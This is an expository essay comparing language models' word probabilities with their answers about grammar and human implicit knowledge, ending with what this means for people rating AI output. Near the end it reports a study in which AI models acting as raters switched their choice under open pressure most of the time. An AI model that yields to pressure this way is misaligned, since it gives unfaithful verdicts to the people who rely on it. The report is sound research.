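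Pasternak attributes this to models rarely emphasising a word without a reason. Both sentences are then improbable because of their formatting, which can obscure the small difference due to meaning. When the question already contains the sentences, it doesn't matter that the model would be unlikely to write them. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual formatting with random symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". Accuracy fell for both methods, but generally less for choices between sentences. Choices were then significantly more accurate than probabilities in 12 combinations of model and question wording, up from five.

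This is a weakness of string probability, similar to the problem with unusual messages. Matching two sentences removes much, but not necessarily all, of the effect of their content and style. The experiment covers only one area of language, so it doesn't show that prompted answers are generally better in these models.

Pasternak's scoring removed any constant bias towards "yes" by comparing how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" for the good sentence and for the bad one. Yes-or-no questions still did poorly, so this bias cannot explain the whole difference between judging one sentence and choosing between two. Seeing both sentences may help a model identify what the question is about, as it seems to help people, but better wording might also have improved the yes-or-no answers.

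Another experiment produced a much larger gap, but it is harder to interpret. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) studied parallel phrases in 80 Latin sermons by Augustine, such as "strength might be weakened, health might be wounded" (in translation). Given one phrase, a model had to rank others from the same sermon by how closely they paralleled it. It scored 1 if it ranked all the true parallels first.

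The researchers also used a probe, a small separate program that learns to find information in a model's internal activity. A probe of a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.93, but the instruction-following version scored 0.18 when asked to rank the phrases. A version with 8 billion parameters did no better when asked. The models ranked a true parallel above another phrase slightly less than half the time, which is no better than guessing.

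The probe may have worked largely by detecting position, so its score may not show extensive knowledge that the model could not report. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, and a program that used only the distance between them scored 0.98. The prompts shuffled the phrases, so the model had to answer without this clue. When McGovern and colleagues tested models on matching stories with the same moral, a task where position could not help, probes and prompted answers both scored about 0.35.

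The probe result is also only indirect evidence of what a model uses. McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can find information that has no effect on the model's output. String probabilities do not have this problem, because they determine how likely the model is to produce each sentence.

### Closed models

McGovern and colleagues also asked two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rank the Latin phrases. The models scored 0.90 and 0.91, close to the score of the probe on the small Llama model. The researchers could not probe the closed models' internal activity, so the experiment does not show whether it contained slightly more information than their answers or much more.

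The comparison with string probabilities is also often impossible for closed models. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide their word probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI also removed the option to get the probability of any chosen word from one version of GPT-3.5. Song and colleagues limited their study to open models because most commercial developers withhold the necessary probabilities. The evidence about the model gap therefore comes mainly from models smaller or older than the leading ones.

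Researchers can still compare a closed model's answers with its claims about what it knows. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), GPT-5 answered 76% of a set of factual questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. Guessing would give about 27% correct, so the model probably knew about 67%, still far more than it claimed. Two Qwen models claimed to know about 70% but answered only 36% or 37% correctly.

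*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar experiment that more closely parallels the self-access test. Models chose which of two names they recognised better. Their answers correlated at about 0.6 with how widely other models knew the names, but hardly at all with their own performance on the names they knew. Models from three companies also agreed closely with one another (0.90). The models seem to have reported which names were famous rather than which they themselves knew well. However, this experiment and the one with GPT-5 concern facts, so neither shows how a closed model's judgments of grammar relate to its probabilities.

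### Learning an artificial language

Reber's participants learned something about letter strings without being able to state the rules. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) adapted three similar experiments for two OpenAI models, the general-purpose GPT-4o and o3-mini, which writes out reasoning before it answers. The models learned from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters.

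The first experiment used nine invented nouns. Some formed their plural with the regular ending *-ka*, and each of the others had its own ending. After reading short paragraphs with these nouns, the models had to give plurals for new nouns. The table shows how often the models used *-ka*, along with results from the original experiment, in which people saw pictures.

| Learners | *-ka* used when five nouns were regular | *-ka* used when three nouns were regular |
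|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

The regular nouns were also the most frequent, so *-ka* made up 75.5% of the plurals in the first set of examples and 59.2% in the second. Adults and o3-mini roughly matched these proportions. GPT-4o used *-ka* much less often, and almost never when only a third of the nouns were regular.

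Ma and Xu then asked the models how they had chosen the endings. In 10 of 15 runs with five regular nouns, and 7 of 15 with three, o3-mini correctly named *-ka* as the regular ending. GPT-4o never did, although it sometimes said there was a regular pattern. It also used *-ka* less often than the ending appeared in the examples, so it may have copied endings it had seen rather than drawn on implicit knowledge.

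The second experiment tested two classes of words, each with its own marker words. The models read 24 correct sentences and then judged 96 new ones, half of them ungrammatical. People made fewer errors as the test went on, but the models did not improve. The models also tended to reject sentences, whereas the earlier models had tended to accept them. GPT-4o rejected all the ungrammatical sentences but accepted only about 60% of the grammatical ones, and o3-mini rejected nearly everything.

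An accuracy score alone would not show that these models failed in different ways. GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time and clearly distinguished the two types of sentence, but it rejected sentences too often. Because o3-mini gave nearly every sentence the same answer, its answers carried almost no information. Its explanations often described accepting only sentences that matched the examples. Yet when asked, it could correct most of the errors by going back to those examples.

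GPT-4o could correct mistakes in word order. It also rejected sentences that paired a marker with the wrong class of word, but it could not correct them. It may have had partial knowledge of the pairings that it could not use to make corrections. It may instead have rejected sentences too readily, since it rejected 40% of the correct ones and would therefore also reject many incorrect ones without identifying the error.

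In the third experiment, people judged 480 strings of letters and the models judged 120, learning after each answer whether they were right. Both models improved with practice and, like people, did better with the simpler of two grammars. The models also answered more questions about the simpler grammar correctly. Ma and Xu describe these questions as a test of implicit knowledge, but answering them correctly would normally count as explicit knowledge, so the results do not separate the two.

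The models' resemblance to people thus depended on the task, and the samples make it hard to generalise. Ma and Xu treated separate runs of one model as separate participants. They also set GPT-4o to always choose the most probable word, which makes repeated runs very similar, so fifteen runs provide much less independent evidence than fifteen people.

### Written-out reasoning

People sometimes do worse at a task when they deliberate or try to explain what they are doing. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether writing out reasoning also harms models' performance on six such tasks from psychology. It did in three of them, which involved learning an artificial grammar, recognising images, and learning categories with exceptions.

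The result for artificial grammars fits the idea that some patterns are easier to use than to describe. A model that writes down a rule after seeing a few examples may follow that rule even if it is wrong or incomplete. But reasoning did not cause the same harm in the other three tasks, so written reasoning does not always hurt models on tasks where deliberation hurts people.

Ma and Xu's experiments are only loosely comparable. GPT-4o did better than o3-mini at judging letter strings, as one might expect if reasoning interferes, but o3-mini was closer to adults in its use of plurals. The two models differ in more than their use of reasoning, so turning reasoning on and off in the same model is a better test.

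*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested people and language models on sentences that people find hard to understand. People scored 28.3% on average, while GPT-5 scored 88.9% when it reasoned before answering. Reasoning generally helped models above a certain size, but it lowered scores more often on garden-path sentences than on other difficult sentences. Garden-path sentences lead readers towards the wrong structure at first, as in "The horse raced past the barn fell".

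Longer reasoning may be a sign that a model finds a sentence difficult, but it is not a close equivalent of the extra fraction of a second a person spends reading a hard word. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote more about garden-path sentences and comparative illusions, such as the one about going to Russia, than about ordinary sentences. But it often wrote around 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) about the ordinary ones, and sometimes around 3,000.

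### Structural priming in models

Researchers can test models for structural priming without asking anything about grammar. They put one sentence in the prompt and measure how it changes the probability of another:

priming effect = log P(target | prime with the same structure) − log P(target | prime with a different structure)

A positive result means the earlier structure made the later one more likely. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) used this method from psychology to investigate whether models encode sentence structure separately from particular words. Branigan and Pickering gave much the same reason for using priming with people.

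The effect also appears in the text that models write. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT and an open model called Vicuna completed sentence fragments about giving and showing. After completing one with a phrase like "the book to the student", they were more likely to use "to" again in the next. The effect was stronger when both fragments had the same verb, as it is in people.

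*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) also found that an unexpected structure has a stronger priming effect on models than an expected one, as it does in people. For example, a double-object sentence is a stronger prime when its verb usually takes "to". But the models' predictions also depended heavily on particular words, so a priming effect does not always reflect structure alone.

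A model's priming effect is harder to link with implicit memory than a person's. People with amnesia seem to forget the prime sentence while keeping its effect. Nothing in the experiment with a model corresponds to this forgetting, since the model calculates its next word from the whole prompt, including the prime. Priming does show that the model's use of language is sensitive to structure, regardless of how it would answer a question about that structure. Researchers can measure this sensitivity even in a closed model by counting the structures it writes, as they did with ChatGPT.

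## Does the human case make the model gap unsurprising?

When Dentella and her colleagues reported that language models were poor judges of grammar, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, answered partly with a comparison to people. Linguists have long known that people can produce well-formed sentences without being able to explain the rules. In the same way, a model might have learned English grammar without having learned what "grammatically correct" means. In full, the argument runs like this:

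1. People have knowledge of their language that their verdicts on sentences miss.
2. Giving a verdict takes abilities beyond that knowledge, such as understanding the question.
3. Both of these things are true of language models too.
4. So it is no surprise that a model's probabilities and its answers disagree.
5. And a wrong answer from a model does not show that it lacks the knowledge.

The claim about wrong answers needs little support from the human evidence. If a correct answer requires several abilities, a model can fail because it lacks any one of them, even if people judge every sentence perfectly. The claim that the gap is unsurprising depends much more on how closely models resemble people, and on which people they are compared with.

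### Fluent speakers and beginners

Hu and colleagues' comparison is about explaining rules. But Dentella's team only asked the models whether sentences were correct, which native speakers can usually judge without being able to state any rules. The human case makes the models' wrong verdicts unsurprising only if people also misjudge sentences that they otherwise handle correctly. Most of the evidence that they do comes from language learners, distracted listeners and misleading sentences. Attentive native speakers' judgments of clear cases usually match the way they speak.

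Someone who thought of GPT-3 as a fluent speaker of English should therefore have found the gap surprising. The model wrote fluently and had no second task to distract it. Some of the test sentences were as simple as "Every child have studied", and a linguist would be puzzled by a native speaker who kept misjudging sentences like that.

The human evidence also includes gaps in the opposite direction. Patients with agrammatic aphasia could judge sentences that they could not produce, so a model with good answers and poor probabilities would have a human precedent. Because the analogy fits either result, it does not predict which one a model will show. The human case makes the gap in early models unsurprising only if answering a question put those models in roughly the position of a beginner or a distracted listener.

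### The extra work of judging

The human case probably makes the model gap unsurprising in one respect, because judging a sentence adds the same steps for people and models. A person has to understand the question, keep the sentence in mind and decide how bad it must be to count as unacceptable. Adults can do most of this long before they take part in an experiment. Song and colleagues note the view that researchers can take such abilities for granted in people but not in models. The added steps are therefore a much bigger obstacle for a small model than for an adult.

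*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives an example from outside grammar. Language models matched or outperformed people on puzzles such as changing the letters MNO the way ABC changes to ABE. When other researchers rearranged the alphabet, the models did worse, which seemed to show that they had no general grasp of analogies. Defenders of the models replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which language models do unreliably. A person can look back at the list. If the defenders are right, the change made the puzzles harder for models for a reason unrelated to analogy.

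The learners of Spanish and the early models both showed a response bias towards "yes", but the models' bias depended heavily on how researchers asked the question. In Dentella's study, people pressed one of two keys, while the models wrote open-ended answers that the researchers then classified. Hu and colleagues gave four OpenAI models the same instructions the people had received, which were to respond with C for a correct sentence and N for an incorrect one. The bias disappeared in all but one model. The two older models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people.

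The learners may have said "yes" because they did not trust their sense that something was wrong. A bias that disappears when the answer format changes probably has a different explanation. Later models leaned towards "no" in the artificial-language experiments.

### One standard for people and models

The argument also assumes that string probabilities show what a model has learned about grammar. Katzir disputes this because, he says, the difference between a likely sentence and a grammatical one is "entirely foreign" to language models. *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) objects to the comparison with people. They argue that testing models on matched pairs applies a different standard to the models and overestimates them. A model that needs such a pair already differs from people, who can judge a sentence without one. Leivada, Günther and Dentella also point out that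 no single probability cut-off separates good sentences from bad ones well.

Hu and colleagues answered this objection in their 2025 paper on string probability. If a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar, a single probability cut-off should be bad at separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The two sentences in a matched pair should also tend to be probable or improbable together, and the difference in their probabilities should correlate with the difference in people's ratings. The researchers confirmed all three predictions with 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

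No cut-off in human reading times would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences either, since a plural noun in a correct sentence can slow readers more than an agreement error does. Psychologists still treat reading times as informative because they can compare matched sentences. If we hold people and models to the same standard, we should therefore allow matched pairs for indirect measures of both.

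Leivada and colleagues have a stronger case about verdicts. To show that models judge sentences as people do, researchers have to compare the models' verdicts with people's, and good string probabilities can't replace that comparison. Hu and colleagues made the right comparison when they gave the models the instructions that human participants received.

They also questioned the answer key, which counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical even though 43% of the participants accepted sentences of this kind. On sentences that used "themselves" for one person, one group of participants followed the key and the other accepted everything, perhaps because their English allows this use. On sentences with one clause nested inside another, people scored 47.1%, slightly below chance. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also concludes that the original negative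 results about models need strong qualification.

A fair comparison sometimes requires giving different subjects different tests. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends "species-fair" tests, which allow for limits unrelated to the knowledge being tested. For example, babies may drop their toys because they cannot control their hands well, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists use a puppet show instead, babies stare longer at a floating object than at one resting on a surface.

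A test that allows for an animal's limits can also confirm that it lacks an ability. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the syntax.

Andrew Lampinen made a similar adjustment for language models, in a study that Millière and Rathkopf describe. Earlier research had found that people were better than models at subject-verb agreement in nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

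The case for blaming a failure on the task is strongest when the subject passes an easier test of the same knowledge. The babies passed such a test, but Nim did not. Small language models pass one when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to matched sentences, so their failure to answer questions about those sentences is weak evidence that they have not learned the grammar.

### What a string probability corresponds to

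A string probability measures how likely a model is to write a sentence, so its nearest human counterpart is a habit of speech, or the choice of a structure in a priming experiment. Reading times and brain responses are less close counterparts because they are reactions to a sentence someone else wrote.

Pasternak suggests that measuring a model's probabilities tests something like human production, while asking it questions tests something like human comprehension, because a question puts the sentence in the model's input. A model doesn't necessarily use the same knowledge to interpret a sentence as it does to write one. On this view, neither method is the single correct measure of what the model knows about language, and researchers need both.

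The division is less clean than this suggests, because researchers calculate a string's probability by feeding the model a finished sentence, which is also a kind of reading. People, too, slow down at words they did not expect. But a low probability does not show whether a word broke a rule or was just unexpected. In people, the difference between two brain responses, the P600 and the N400, can sometimes help distinguish these cases.

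Recording a model's internal activity gives researchers a closer analogue to a brain response. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* reports tests of 25 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The researchers recorded the activity, a long list of numbers, at the end of each sentence and, for some materials, at the word where the ungrammatical version goes wrong. They averaged the numbers separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then used the difference between the two averages to classify new sentences.

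They also ran a control that would suit an ERP experiment. At the word before the error, when both versions were still grammatical, the method did about as well as one trained on shuffled labels. Elsewhere it reliably distinguished the two types of sentence. A difference found with one kind of error helped identify other kinds and, to some extent, errors in other languages. Plausibility and similar properties could not fully explain the results. This is evidence against Katzir's view that models have no distinction between grammatical and likely.

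People and models also judge sentences differently. A person's brain first responds to the error, then goes through several more steps to produce an answer, and any of those steps could lose the information. A model produces "Yes" by the same kind of word prediction that gives the probability of the sentence.

This makes the model more like the Philadelphians who denied using "anymore" the way they did than like a reader whose brain registers an error in a sentence she accepts. The parallel is narrow, though, because the Philadelphians were wrong about a feature of their local dialect, while the early models gave wrong answers about ordinary English grammar.

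### A learner with a textbook

Language models can learn from grammar books and online discussions of usage as well as from ordinary prose. A model's training data may include the rule that a singular subject takes a singular verb, along with a vast number of examples. Native speakers learn most of their grammar from examples alone, so in this respect models are more like people who learn a second language in a classroom, such as Jiang's Chinese learners of English, who knew the plural rule but did not seem to use it while reading.

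The larger models in the study by Song and colleagues fit this comparison because they did better when asked than when tested by probabilities. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for inferences about meaning, such as taking "some" to mean "not all". Questions generally gave more accurate results than direct probabilities, although no single wording was consistently the best.

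*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports a pattern that looks even more like classroom learning. The researchers calculated how much a model gained from a question in the language being tested:

prompt gain = accuracy when asked in that language − accuracy of direct probabilities

The gain was close to zero for languages with plenty of training text and clearly positive for languages with little. The paper attributes this to the instructions helping a model apply knowledge that its probabilities reflect only weakly. Similarly, a student who has heard little of a language has to rely more on rules.

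The instructions may also help in a simpler way, by identifying the language of the sentence. A single sentence in a rare language gives the model much less evidence of which language it is. For languages with moderate or large amounts of text, smaller models benefited more from the questions. This conflicts with Hu and Frank's earlier finding that questions put smaller models at a greater disadvantage.

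Large models differ from classroom learners in fluency, because they write English very well while such learners often struggle to speak. A large model may be closer to a native speaker who later studied grammar, and whose answers could come from either implicit or explicit knowledge.

If a model's answers come from descriptions of English, Pasternak notes, its explicit knowledge may be "akin to knowing a bread recipe or a chess opening". Correct answers would then be a poor measure of its competence in the language. Researchers could test whether the answers come from descriptions by using grammatical distinctions that no book or website describes. If learning from descriptions is the only reason large models do better when asked, their advantage should disappear. The examples from *Linguistic Inquiry* are unsuitable for this test because linguists published them with the verdicts.

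### Whether models have competence and performance

Hu and Levy proposed treating a model's string probabilities as its competence and its answers as its performance. This suited the early models they tested, but it suits larger models less well. Performance can fall short of competence for many reasons, but it should not regularly exceed it, and the largest models' answers were regularly better than their string probabilities.

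Katzir argues against any such distinction in models. People who misread a sentence can often correct themselves with more time, but for a language model, he wrote, "further time and resources are of no use". Hu and Levy point out that models can correct some errors when the prompt includes examples, or when they write out their reasoning before answering.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a clearer counterexample, an experimental model from 2025 that can repeat its internal calculation before it predicts a word. One test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars "because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions, the model gave "jars" the higher probability. After more, it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. Its parameters did not change, so the extra calculation let it recover from its initial error, which Katzir thought only people could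 do.

Katzir's claim is therefore too strong, but this does not make string probabilities the right measure of competence. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard. By this definition, a model's string probabilities can also fall short of its competence. Unusual formatting, for example, seems to have hidden some of what Pasternak's models had learned about emphasis. Millière and Rathkopf still agree with Hu and Frank that comparing probabilities is the more valid test of grammar.

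They add that one process in a model can interfere with another. In one experiment, a small model had already developed a general method for a kind of arithmetic, but memorised answers kept interfering with its output until later in training. A question about grammar might cause similar interference if it triggers a habit of answering "yes".

Song and colleagues draw a sharper line. They conclude that models have explicit knowledge about language that is dissociated from the implicit knowledge they use to generate text. Their main evidence is that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-twin. But the answers might still be a very noisy reading of the model's own probabilities. In the simplest version of that theory, for two models A and B:

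match between A's answers and B's probabilities = match between A's answers and A's probabilities × similarity of A's and B's probabilities

Suppose a model's answers correlate at 0.25 with its own probabilities, and those probabilities correlate at 0.95 with its near-twin's. The model's answers should then correlate at about 0.24 with the near-twin's probabilities, and an experiment could easily miss the difference between 0.25 and 0.24.

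Less similar models provide a better test. If the similarity were only 0.6, the match should fall to 0.15, but in the experiment it was only 0.03 lower for unrelated models. The answers probably depend largely on something all the models have learned, such as which sentences are correct English. This supports Song and colleagues against the noisy-reading theory. It does not prove there are two separate stores of knowledge, because a single network could process a question and a plain sentence in partly different ways.

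Models may have better access to other facts about themselves. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes several studies in which researchers trained models to report their internal states. In another study, models trained to favour risky choices could describe this tendency. The paper also credits a 2025 study by Lindsey with demonstrating privileged access, meaning access that an outsider lacks. These results make it harder to claim that models cannot introspect at all, but they do not show that models use their own string probabilities when they judge grammar.

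### Similar gaps with different causes

Any two imperfect tests will sometimes disagree, even when both depend on the same knowledge, so researchers could have expected some gap in models without knowing any psychology. The human case would explain more if the human and model gaps had the same cause. One way to find out is to see what makes each gap smaller.

In the tone experiment, native speakers caught far more of the errors when the tone came later, so divided attention explained much of their difficulty. A model answering a single question has no second task that could be removed. Its answers are more likely to improve with a clearer question, a few examples or a larger network. Adults who already understand the question should benefit much less from a clearer one.

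People and models both do better when they choose between two matched sentences than when they judge one alone, so a badly placed threshold is probably one cause of both gaps. But this explains only part of either gap, and the effect of formatting on string probabilities has no obvious equivalent in a brain response.

Awareness is the clearest difference between the human and model cases. Researchers can measure the model gap without deciding whether the model is aware of anything, and even a perfect match between the human and model results would not show whether it is.

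### A self-access test for people

Song and colleagues' method could help compare people and models more directly. Researchers would test whether a speaker's verdicts match her own reactions during reading better than they match those of another speaker of the same dialect. Linguists normally assume that a native speaker consults her own grammar. But she has also spent years hearing how other people speak and what they consider correct, so her verdicts might partly describe their speech.

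The experiment would need sentences that speakers of the same dialect disagree about. If everyone reacts to an error the same way, another person's reading times will predict a speaker's verdicts as well as her own do. The sentences with singular "themselves" are promising because the participants in Dentella's study fell into two groups. Researchers would need perhaps 20 such constructions, with many matched sentences for each.

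In one session, participants would read for meaning while a computer recorded how much each construction slowed them down. Some days later, they would rate new sentences with the same constructions, so they couldn't rely on their memory of particular sentences. The researchers would then correlate each person's ratings across the constructions with their own slowdowns and with everyone else's. They would also measure how similar each pair of people's slowdowns were, as Song and colleagues did with the models' probabilities.

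*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) explains why the comparison with another person is necessary. Someone who reads her temperature from a thermometer can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who reads it. The paper proposes that a model introspects only if it can learn about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation.

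They applied this idea to a setting also called temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Each model wrote a sentence and then classified its own temperature as high or low. The answer was nearly always "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models were also no better at identifying their own temperature than another model's. Similarly, a person could notice that a sentence is strange and assume that she must have hesitated while reading it. Another speaker could make the same inference, so it would not give her own verdicts any advantage.

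Measurement error would make the human experiment much harder than the original, because a person's slowdowns vary from one session to the next. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 between a speaker's ratings and her own slowdowns, and 0.4 between her ratings and someone else's. If the slowdowns have a reliability of 0.3 and the ratings 0.8, researchers would observe correlations of about 0.29 and 0.20. They would need many participants and many sentences per participant to detect the difference.

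The correction for similarity would also need to change. A model's probabilities correlate perfectly with themselves, so Song and colleagues could set each model's similarity to itself at 1. A person's slowdowns in two sessions would correlate at only about 0.3 in this example. Using 1 for her would make the expected match between her ratings and her own slowdowns too high, which could hide real self-access.

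If speakers' verdicts matched their own reactions best, people would have a connection between judging and processing that Song and colleagues could not find in models. That would not prove that the verdicts came from implicit knowledge. A speaker who learned at school that singular "themselves" is wrong might hesitate at it and reject it because of that lesson. Researchers could ask participants which rules they remember and see whether the closer match remains for constructions that nobody was taught about.

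If another speaker's reactions predicted a person's verdicts as well as the person's own reactions did, people would look more like the models. But because the measurements are so noisy, researchers would first have to show that the experiment could have detected a modest advantage for the person's own reactions.

Some experiments on learners and bilinguals come close to this design. Tanner and colleagues linked students' brain responses to how well the students judged German sentences, but this does not show whether a student's judgments of particular constructions correspond to her own brain responses to them. The Turkish–German study measured reading times and ratings for the same sentences, but from different people.

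The answer may also depend on the construction. If a Philadelphian uses the local "anymore" but denies it, a neighbour who has heard her talk might describe her speech more accurately than she does. She may be much more accurate about a construction that nobody has ever corrected or remarked on.

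## What this means for people who rate AI output

AI developers depend on stated judgments at least as much as linguists do. A language model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably give helpful answers, so developers ask people to compare its answers and train it on the results. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) describes it in three steps. Raters read a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts the raters' choices. The developers then train the language model to write answers that get high scores.

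Most reward models use the same formula to turn scores into predictions:

probability that a rater picks A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the probability is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. Developers also use raters' choices to evaluate finished models, by counting how often people prefer one model's answers to another's.

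A reward model learns from many thousands of choices, so the raters' random mistakes partly cancel out, much as unrelated brain activity does in an averaged ERP. Mistakes that most raters share remain in the reward model. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, for instance, the reward model will learn to score confidence highly, and the language model will learn to sound confident.

### What carries over from sentence judgments

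Picking the better of two AI answers resembles the forced-choice task, which was the most sensitive way to collect sentence judgments when the two sentences were closely matched. AI answers rarely match that closely. One may be longer, friendlier and less accurate, so the rater has to decide how much each difference matters. This is more like choosing between two random sentences, which worked much less well.

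Native speakers already know the grammar that a sentence experiment tests, but no rater knows every fact that an AI answer might contain. A rater who has never learned when a treaty was signed cannot register that the date is wrong, so a recording of her brain would not reveal the error.

A rater who picks a flawed answer may have sensed the flaw but chosen the answer anyway. The ERP and reading studies looked for this kind of dissociation, and a better question or a measure taken during reading might reveal that she sensed it. Neither would help if she never registered the flaw. Raters can also misstate the reason for their choice. The choice may still be sound, just as a native speaker can judge a sentence correctly and then state the wrong rule.

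### Mistaken reasons

The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people name a plausible cause, so they are right only when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice.

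In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up before an electric shock but not when a snake appeared. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not their heartbeat. Yet the two groups gave similar answers when asked how frightened they were of snakes. Similarly, in most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, people's behaviour or bodily reactions changed but what they said did not differ significantly. As with grammar, this could be partly because a question about fear is a less sensitive measure than the distance someone keeps from a snake.

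*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises another experiment, which is closer to the work of a rater. People chose between four identical pairs of stockings, and they picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by citing differences that did not exist, and nobody mentioned position. Asking people for their reasons would not have revealed this bias, but a developer could remove its effect by putting the options in random order.

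Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the experiments used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one experiment found clear evidence that people had some access to their reasons. The safest conclusion is that a rater's explanation is a clue worth checking. If she writes that an answer gets a date wrong, someone can look up the date, whether or not the date decided her choice.

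### Raters who defend an answer they rejected

Wu tested raters of AI answers with a method from research on "choice blindness", in which an experimenter secretly switches what a person has chosen. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. After half of the choices, Wu showed them the chosen answer alone on a new page and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page displayed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

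The raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. The table shows what they wrote about.

| Content of the justification | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 9% |
| Details from the answer the rater had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped answer | 21% |
| General praise that would fit either answer | 35.5% |

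In one example from the third group, a rater chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed an answer that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the rater praised it for being specific and accurate.

Wu interprets the 34.5% as implicit memory, because these raters described their original choice without reporting that it had disappeared. But they may have known what they wanted to write and not reread the page, since the task gave them no reason to.

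The swaps are also weak evidence of whether the original choices were good. In ordinary rating, nobody switches the answers, and the computer records the choice before the rater explains it, although Wu treats an unreported swap as a corrupted piece of training data. The study does show that many raters will justify an answer without checking it.

A less dramatic result may matter more. The pairs came from a public dataset in which earlier raters had already marked the better answer, and the new raters agreed with them only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. According to Wu, the researchers who built the dataset had agreed with their own raters about 63% of the time. If every pair had one right answer, and two people were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, their agreement would be:

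agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Here *p* is the chance that each person is right. Agreement of 63% would mean that each is right about 75% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because some disagreements are only differences in taste, or lower, because people who make the same mistakes agree more often than the formula assumes.

Some people notice a swap and don't mention it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the researchers made eight swaps per person. The participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick, the participants correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass. They could have done this by remembering their original choices, without having noticed the swaps when they happened. But 30 of the 41 had mentioned the changes before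 hearing the explanation. Ten people never objected during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

These participants had consciously noticed a mismatch but, for social reasons, did not mention it in their answers. Their pupils also widened more after a swap than after a correct picture, whether or not they objected. In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, 23 people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, so whether people silently notice a swap seems to depend on how easy the options are to tell apart and remember. Two paragraphs of unfamiliar text are probably harder to remember than two photographs. Still, nine of Wu's raters who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a final questionnaire.

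Developers increasingly use AI models as raters, but Wu found related weaknesses in them. In this version of the experiment, a model picked one of two answers and explained why, then read a message that calmly said it had picked the other. Nine of fifteen models accepted the mistake no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The models could still read their earlier explanation. When their first reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the mistake 52% of the time instead of 1.5%, although six models still caught nearly every mistake. Open pressure had a much larger effect. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time.

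### Factual errors that raters miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the clearest evidence of a shared mistake among raters. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts, most of them by AI models, for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Another group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. In the researchers' analysis, refusals lowered the quality rating the most. Factual errors, and errors in repeating information from the prompt, lowered it much less.

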